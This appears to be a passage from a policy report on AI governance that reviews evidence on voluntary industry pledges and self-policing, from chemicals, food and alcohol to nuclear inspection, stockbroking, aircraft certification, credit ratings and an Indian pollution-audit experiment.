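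Social media companies have for years shared databases for identifying harmful files, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The databases store a short code, called a hash, for each known file, so companies do not have to share the files themselves. When somebody uploads a file, the platform calculates its hash and looks for a match. A British charity runs a similar service, StopNCII, for adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them. They create the hash on their own device, without sending the picture to anyone.

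These databases work well against copies. A platform with the hash of a fake image of Taylor Swift could have blocked many repeat uploads within seconds. But a generator can produce a new image every time, which would match nothing until someone reported it. The victim may not know that the image exists. Each platform also chooses whether to take part. Telegram refused for years to join the Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains hashes of child abuse images, before joining in December 2024.

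Content labels do not require anyone to have seen the file before. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others support a common standard, C2PA, that attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The record helps an honest publisher prove that a photograph is real. It is much weaker against a dishonest one, because taking a screenshot usually removes it and a person running a downloaded model can leave it out. Some generators also hide a watermark in the image itself, which is harder to remove.

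A missing label does not show that an image is real, and the labels that survive reach viewers only if platforms choose to display them. Labels would have done little against the Russian and Iranian campaigns, which relied mostly on text that people could copy and paste. They are also little comfort to the victim of a fake sexual image, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

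## What voluntary pledges changed in chemicals, food and alcohol

AI companies' pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. Chemical, food and alcohol companies have made similar pledges for much longer, mostly with little or no outside enforcement. Because governments collect figures on pollution and diet, researchers have been able to study whether companies that signed did better than they would have without signing.

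### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. This and other accidents damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In US polls, the share of people who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company could do little by itself to protect its reputation.

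The industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

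Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have much the same structure.

### Whether members polluted less

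US law requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, a period covering the years before and after Responsible Care began. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

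The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, but also dirtier than similar companies. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. They advised caution about claiming that the program had made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

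A member could still have advertised impressive progress, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, especially among non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good, but through its effect on non-members rather than members.

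### The problem of who joins

The effect of these programmes is hard to measure mainly because companies choose whether to join. Suppose members cut their emissions by 3% a year and non-members by 5%. The programme could still have tripled the members' progress if they had old plants and would have managed only 1% without it, or it could have held them back if they would have managed 5%. Comparing the two averages cannot show which is true, because nobody can observe what the members would have done otherwise.

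The opposite error can occur when companies that already plan large cuts join to get credit for them, which makes a useless programme look effective. The AI compliance scores have this weakness too.

King and Lenox's adjustment for permanent differences between companies helps, but it relies on the few that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution from the plant being studied.

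An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Responsible Care more attractive to Dow. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although the New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. Researchers can use many such cases to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

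Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

This method works only if Dow's plants don't learn much from each other. If engineers in New Jersey developed a cleaner process and shared it with Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would affect Louisiana's pollution directly and the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this, but these cannot rule it out completely. Still, two teams using different methods found no reduction in members' pollution.

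King and Lenox suggest that joining a safety programme could make a plant dirtier because membership can work as a smoke screen. If careful and careless companies all belong to the same programme, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. A company that has an accident can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The weakest performers gain most from this protection and can then spend less on cleaning up.

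A voluntary pledge can hide a company's poor performance only while outsiders cannot see how each company performs. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries, and no equally detailed data exist on the failures of AI models.

### Accidents and outside certification

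Responsible Care did better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar-looking non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

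The larger estimate relies on regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join, and assumes that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. That assumption is debatable, because a company that replaces old equipment to reduce pollution may also make its plant less likely to explode. But both methods found a benefit, and this is the best evidence in favour of Responsible Care.

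The same programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news. Routine emissions mostly affect neighbours, who may never notice them. A company therefore has more to gain from advice on preventing explosions than on cutting emissions, whether or not anyone enforces the codes.

The programme told its critics that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and begun to require outside verification of security, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, all members had to get certification from an outside auditor. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King took some credit for the improvements, citing a federal report as evidence that his research with Lenox had directly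 helped the programme.

But certification seems to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at plants outside the programme, and found no statistically discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

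Certification may still have made the programme slightly safer, since serious accidents are rare and a small improvement would be easy to miss. But neither study found anything like the transformation that critics had hoped outside checks would bring.

This is probably because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not that its emissions were below a certain level. A plant with high emissions could still pass if its system was well run. The external audits in the Joint Commitment have a similar gap.

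### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the Department of Health in England launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. They wrote a plan for each pledge and reported their progress every year. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, expected "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up.

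The Deal covered the whole of England, which left no obvious comparison group. For *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015), researchers instead read the companies' plans and judged whether each action would have happened without the Deal. They rated the plans separately, then agreed on a rating in pairs. They took the plans at face value, which probably gave the Deal too much credit.

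The six food pledges that researchers studied produced 312 planned actions. The Deal had probably caused 82 of these (26%) and might have caused another 116 (37%). The remaining 114 (37%) were already complete or under way. Nearly half of the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers judged that none did so because of the Deal.

The shares were lower still for the other subjects. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), which draws the whole evaluation together, found that the Deal had probably caused 15% of the actions on physical activity, 11% of those on alcohol and 7% of those on health at work.

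All of these figures depend on researchers' judgement, and a company may sometimes need a public pledge to finish something it has already started. But the companies' own accounts were similar. One business representative told the evaluators that "99% of [the pledges] will be what people are doing, anyway". Another participant said their organisation had chosen pledges it was already delivering.

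The way the Deal's organisers drew up the pledges made this likely. Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network, including the chair. Few companies will volunteer for something that reduces their sales, and these companies helped to write the list of pledges they would choose from.

The alcohol pledges mostly offered information. In one, companies promised to label over 80% of products on the shelf with their alcohol content, health guidelines and a warning about drinking when pregnant. Outsiders can easily check such a promise, but reading a label does not necessarily make people drink less. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* records that they objected to the industry's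 conflict of interest, the weak measures, and the unclear consequences for companies that broke their promises.

The food pledges also left out limits on marketing unhealthy food, including to children, although Knai and colleagues count such limits among the most effective ways to improve diets. Some companies listed their work with schools, such as teaching materials and cooking classes, as progress on the pledge to cut calories. Knai and colleagues warn that these partnerships help food companies make their brands familiar to children. A company could therefore report work that also advertised its brand as a contribution to public health.

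Consumption of artificial trans fats, which increase the risk of heart disease, fell sharply in the UK, but very little of the fall was due to the Deal. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys in which the share of UK adults eating more than the recommended limit of trans fats fell from 57% to 2.5%. The later surveys covered at most the first year of the Deal, which is very little time for such a large change. *An evaluation of a public–private partnership to reduce artificial trans fatty acids* (Knai, James and colleagues, 2017) also estimated that 91% of the 90 organisations that signed the trans fat pledge had already removed these fats, or begun to, before the Deal started.

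### Salt, before and after the government stepped back

Britain had already run a more successful voluntary programme. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, pressed food companies to use less salt. It set targets for 85 kinds of food, checked progress and ran public campaigns. Companies could refuse, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory if too few cooperated. From 2011 the Responsibility Deal gave the industry much more control.

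| | Food Standards Agency programme, 2003–2010 | Responsibility Deal, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | The agency | The agency at first, then industry partners |
| Who checked | The agency, which published the results | The Department of Health, using companies' reports |
| Threat of a law | Repeated threats from ministers | No comparable threat |
| Yearly fall in men's daily salt intake | 0.20 grams | 0.11 grams |
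| Yearly fall in women's daily salt intake | 0.12 grams | 0.07 grams |

The figures on salt intake come from national surveys that measured the salt in adults' urine over 24 hours, which is much more reliable than asking people what they ate. Salt intake kept falling after 2011, but the yearly fall was more than 40% smaller than before for both men and women.

Only two of these surveys, in 2011 and 2014, took place after the change. Companies may also have made the easiest cuts first, in which case progress would have slowed under any government. Some of the earlier success may have come from the public campaigns rather than the companies. Even so, the slowdown is what one would expect if government pressure had caused much of the earlier progress.

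Incomplete participation was another weakness of the Deal. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that the Deal's 2012 salt pledge had 78 participants but that several large companies stayed out. Customers who are used to salty food may prefer it, so a company that cuts salt risks losing them to a competitor that has not. A believable threat to regulate every company reduces that risk, because the competitor expects to have to cut salt too.

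### Reviews of many schemes

A few case studies could easily be unrepresentative, so broader reviews are useful. The UK government has been particularly interested in their results because its official principles treat rules as a last resort, according to the National Audit Office's *Using alternatives to regulation to achieve policy objectives* (2014).

The RSPB, a British conservation charity, examined more than 150 voluntary schemes from around the world in *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015). Its summary, *Getting the balance right between carrots, sticks and belief*, reported that over 80% of the schemes performed poorly on at least one indicator and that most set relatively unambitious targets. Howe (2015) noted in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation* that many schemes missed even these targets and that many had few participants.

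The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because a scheme could do badly on one indicator, do well on all the others and still be worth having. The RSPB also campaigns for stronger environmental protection, so it is not neutral. The finding about unambitious targets is more damaging, since it suggests that even schemes that met their targets may have achieved little.

McCarthy and Morling also questioned the claim that voluntary schemes are cheaper, finding no compelling evidence that the ones that worked cost less overall. According to a summary by TABLE, a research group that studies food systems, voluntary schemes mainly moved the costs of monitoring and enforcement from the public sector to private companies.

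The systematic review by Blanchard and colleagues is narrower but more rigorous. It covers 17 studies, published between 2010 and 2020, of seven partnerships with food companies in four countries. The results were mixed. Of the 12 studies that measured effects on food or diets, the reviewers rated eight as low quality and none as high, mainly because many did not compare participating companies with companies outside the partnership. Three of the five studies that reported benefits had possible competing interests, such as funding from the food industry.

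An American pledge in the review shows how a company can beat a target without changing its plans. Sixteen large food manufacturers promised that together they would sell one trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and they sold 6.4 trillion fewer. But the industry launched the pledge in 2009, so the companies could count reductions from before then.

Researchers then used household purchases from 2000 to 2008 to project what people would have bought without the pledge, allowing for economic conditions. People bought more calories from the participating companies than projected, while their purchases from other companies fell further than projected. The participants had set a target so low that they could beat it many times over while still selling more calories than their earlier trend predicted.

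A clear target may still help. In New Zealand, a heart charity asked the main bread manufacturers to reduce sodium to 450 milligrams per 100 grams. The share of breads that met this target rose from 49% in 2007 to 90% in 2010. The study had no comparison group, so other causes are possible. But the charity chose a target that about half the breads did not yet meet, and anyone could check whether a bread met it. In Australia, a government partnership with the food industry had set only 12 of a possible 137 targets after about six years.

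### What a threat of regulation adds

Defenders of voluntary schemes can reasonably object that many of these pledges were not backed by a threat of legislation. Companies behave differently if they expect a failed pledge to lead to a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson in which some companies cut pollution because of this threat, even though others do nothing.

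In a hypothetical example, ten companies face a possible law that would cost each of them 5. The government won't pass it if at least six companies make a voluntary cut, which costs each of them 3. If exactly six make the cut, none of them gains by stopping, because it would save 3 but trigger the law and pay 5. The other four pay nothing.

This works only if the companies believe the threat. If they think the government has only a 50% chance of acting, a company that stops saves 3 and loses 2.5 on average, so the scheme collapses. For the scheme to hold in this example, companies must put the chance above 60%. Even then, only six companies make cuts, while the law would have covered all ten.

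Among the cases here, British salt reduction is the best support for the argument that self-regulation can succeed. King, whose work with Lenox is often used against self-regulation, also thinks it can succeed. He writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they also need clear and impartial checks. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. They also describe a Mexican programme that uses a reward instead, letting companies certified as clean delay inspections and possible fines.

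The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* says that the threat of regulation can motivate companies to regulate themselves, but suggests that monitoring without a direct threat may improve results more. The salt programme had both, so its results don't show which mattered more.

Studies that compare members with non-members can also miss the effect of a threatened law, because the law would apply to both. If companies outside a scheme clean up to avoid the law, members will look no better than non-members even though the threat has worked. Such a threat might explain part of the improvement among chemical companies outside Responsible Care. The same argument does not apply to the Responsibility Deal, whose evaluators looked at each company's plans and found that most of the actions had probably or possibly already begun.

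A pledge can also weaken the threat of regulation that makes it work, because it gives politicians a reason to wait. A government that treats regulation as a last resort has to give a voluntary scheme time to fail. Companies that reported old plans as new progress under the Responsibility Deal made failure harder to see. Some participants told the evaluators that they had joined partly to stave off regulation, although they mentioned their reputation and social responsibility more often. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used confidential industry documents to argue that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was a publicity effort also meant to stave off regulation.

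It is much harder to show that a pledge delayed a law, because nobody knows what a government would have done without the pledge. US law had come to cover most of Responsible Care's original practices by 2002, so the programme did not permanently prevent regulation.

For AI companies in the United States, the threat from Congress does not look very strong. State laws are currently a more believable threat, unless Congress overrides them.

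## When industry self-policing works, and when it fails

Some industries have gone well beyond pledges by setting up their own inspectors or taking over part of a government agency's inspection work. In nuclear power, stockbroking, aviation and credit rating, people paid by the industry judged whether a company or its product was sound. The nuclear inspectors did fairly well, and the credit raters did very badly. An experiment in India helps explain why, because it changed who paid pollution auditors and measured the effect.

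### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects their reactors.

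After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, looked at whether oil companies could copy INPO. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO's inspections. Each team has about 20 people. Roughly a third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up their findings. At the time, INPO inspected all 66 US sites every two years.

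INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and reveals every grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

This meeting seems to change what chief executives pay attention to. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal units in Ohio.

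The utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

Bad grades also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, insures them against plant damage and lost power. It charges lower premiums to plants with top INPO grades, and a utility that left INPO would risk losing its coverage. However, this insurance mainly covers the utilities' own losses, not those of people who live nearby.

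INPO has no legal power over its members. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses and inspects reactors and fines their owners. The difference mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees slept during their shifts. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. The owner then wrote a recovery plan, which an INPO panel condemned so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

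The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant established the reputation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because it showed that the industry would act against one of its own members. But INPO had spent more than two years trying to persuade the plant's owner to improve before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO had no power to do.

The public sees very little of INPO's work. In GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's auditors found that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plant but could not take copies away. INPO argued that if the reports were public, utilities would be less candid and would aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. That argument is reasonable, especially since the NRC carried out its own inspections and published them.

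The secrecy still kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC published about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen. The NRC had also cut back one kind of inspection in 1982, from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing something similar. GAO found no evidence that, by 1991, the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

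### Whether INPO made reactors safer

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known study of INPO. Its title refers to the utilities' belief that one more accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like "an island unto itself", but afterwards each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Rees concluded that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful.

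Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are a good way to learn how peer pressure works but less useful for measuring how much safer it made the reactors. The industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Every US utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

Later researchers tried modelling instead. In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Khan studied how a voluntary regulator affected the industry. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that MIT modelling from 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This result depends on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without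 INPO, so it is weaker evidence than a real comparison group would provide.

The cost of shutdowns may explain why utilities cooperate with INPO. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO pays for itself if it prevents one shutdown per reactor about every ten years. Few safety programmes offer such a direct return to the companies that fund them.

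INPO has also had a serious failure. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The corrosion had built up over several years while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant.

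The NRC did no better, which matters because a second set of inspectors improves safety only if it doesn't miss the same problems as the first. The agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that, on the same day in April 2002, the NRC named Davis-Besse one of the country's best-performing plants and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the agency had all failed to review experience from other reactors properly.

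INPO may now be losing influence over the industry. Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026, although others said they might join. The NRC also plans fewer inspections of existing plants, partly because its chairman considers the industry's safety culture very strong. If both trends continue, some new reactors could get less scrutiny from both INPO and the government.

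### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

A US stockbroking firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade, so a ban can end the business. FINRA writes rules, sends examiners to firms and punishes firms that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and can change them.

The firms fund FINRA through fees. Its budget is about $1.3 billion, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry, to prevent the firms from controlling the body they fund. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

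FINRA uses its powers regularly. FINRA (2009), in a review of its own examinations, gave yearly averages for 2004 to 2008 that include the work of the two bodies that merged to form it in 2007:

| Action | Yearly average, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 |
| Individual brokers banned | 433 |
| Individual brokers suspended | 396 |
| Fines | $97.4 million |
| Money returned to customers | $105 million |

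At the end of 2008, FINRA oversaw 4,895 firms and about 665,000 individual brokers, and it was banning roughly one broker in 1,500 each year. We can't tell from these figures whether it caught most wrongdoing or very little of it, but no AI company has faced enforcement on this scale.

### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of the 100 busy stocks in their study, though they were allowed to. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices therefore stayed at 2/8 of a dollar (25 cents) or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to that gap, and more competition might have cut the loss to $125.

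FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned Nasdaq and supervised its dealers, but had not stopped them from keeping wide gaps between their buying and selling prices. The dealers eventually paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. The SEC also required changes to the association's governing boards, including seats for members of the public. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because price records were available to outsiders. The association had the same records and much more, but the dealers who profited were its own members.

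The failure to catch Bernard Madoff had different causes. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades, paying old investors with new investors' money. Estimated losses came to $64 billion, including profits he had invented. FINRA stated in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that it or its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years.

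FINRA had authority over Madoff's brokerage but not over his business of managing investors' money, where he committed the fraud. He kept that business on a separate floor and told FINRA he had no customer accounts. In 2006 the SEC made him register as an investment adviser. FINRA ran the registration database, but its examiners had no direct access to the entries and relied almost entirely on what firms told them.

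FINRA has less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, who sold investors fraudulent certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor about the certificates. One of them, the SEC's Fort Worth office, sent a five-page letter that called the business a "possible fraudulent scheme" and explained why the returns were impossible. The predecessor's Dallas staff doubted that they had authority over the certificates and cut their investigation short. Stanford's firm paid a $10,000 fine over its advertising. By the time the SEC closed the scheme in 2009, investors' holdings had grown from about $1.5 billion to $7.2 billion.

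These findings come from a committee of FINRA's own public governors, whose lawyers interviewed only current FINRA staff. The report was harsh, even though these ties to FINRA might have softened it. The committee recommended a specialised fraud unit and checks of firms' data against independent sources.

Government inspectors made similar mistakes. The SEC (2009) reviewed its own examinations of Madoff and found that its staff had not obtained independent data to verify the trades he claimed. If they had, they would probably have discovered that he had made the trades up. So the Madoff case suggests that inspectors of either kind should verify a company's claims independently. It is not good evidence that a government agency would have done better than FINRA.

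The SEC had also tried a much looser approach with the biggest investment banks. Under a voluntary programme that began in 2004, it largely left the banks to assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". FINRA missed some huge frauds, but at least it had examiners and could punish its members.

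### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe. Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA delegates part of the certification work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. At Boeing, employees paid by the company check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can withhold a certificate or ground an aircraft, so in principle these employees have a powerful public agency behind them.

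The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people and led countries around the world to ground the aircraft, as the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* records.

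After an 18-month inquiry, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). An earlier version of its findings explained how the FAA's delegation to Boeing went wrong. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, and the committee believed this was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

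Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid that training, because airlines save money if pilots can switch to a new model without time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. The employees who checked the design for the FAA therefore worked for a company that would lose money if the regulator required simulator training because of MCAS.

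CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that several Boeing engineers and test pilots had expressed concerns about the system, but nobody fixed the problems. Like OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, Boeing had the expertise it needed but did not act on it.

The FAA did not make up for Boeing's failures. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". Boeing and the FAA had completed the certification process but missed or ignored the flaw that made the aircraft unsafe.

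The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary viewed delegation more favorably. The panel warned that radical changes could undermine the expertise and collaboration behind aviation's remarkable safety record (FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*). It had a point, since US airlines became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating a lot of work. But in February 2021, the transportation department's inspector general also found that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation had hindered its oversight of the MAX.

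The two positions can be reconciled. Delegation can work as long as the regulator keeps enough experts to challenge the company and listens to them. It becomes dangerous when the company has decided what counts as important, so the regulator no longer knows which parts of the design to examine.

Boeing faced serious consequences only after the crashes. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

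### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch produce most of them. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the company or bank issuing the bond has usually paid. Many pension funds and banks could buy only highly rated bonds, so a good rating was very valuable to the issuer.

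This conflict of interest was especially bad for bonds made from bundles of home loans. A bank could show its planned bond to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. A few banks created a large share of these bonds, so an agency that rated one bank's bond strictly could lose a lot of future business.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades don't by themselves prove that the rating agencies were biased. The agencies had assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and many investors made the same mistake with their own money.

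*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of other debts. The team that monitored these bonds judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. General ignorance about house prices does not easily explain this, since both teams worked for the same agency.

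Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which suggests that its ratings were not simply its honest opinion.

The agencies had little to fear from anyone else. The SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes, but it had no real power to supervise them until 2007. Standard & Poor's and Moody's paid roughly $2.2 billion between them to settle government claims over their ratings, but not until 2015 and 2017. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for the work upfront. This made it more expensive to shop around for a good rating, but the issuer still chose the agency.

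### An experiment on who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. The auditor reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. But the factory chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

The system already had rules against cheating. Auditors needed a licence, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose the licence for a false report. Nobody thought these rules worked. A proper audit would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 ($480), so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

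With the board's help, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 at all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
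- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers' figures.

To set the bonus, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the difference by the usual spread of readings. They then averaged the results, so an auditor who matched the engineers exactly scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

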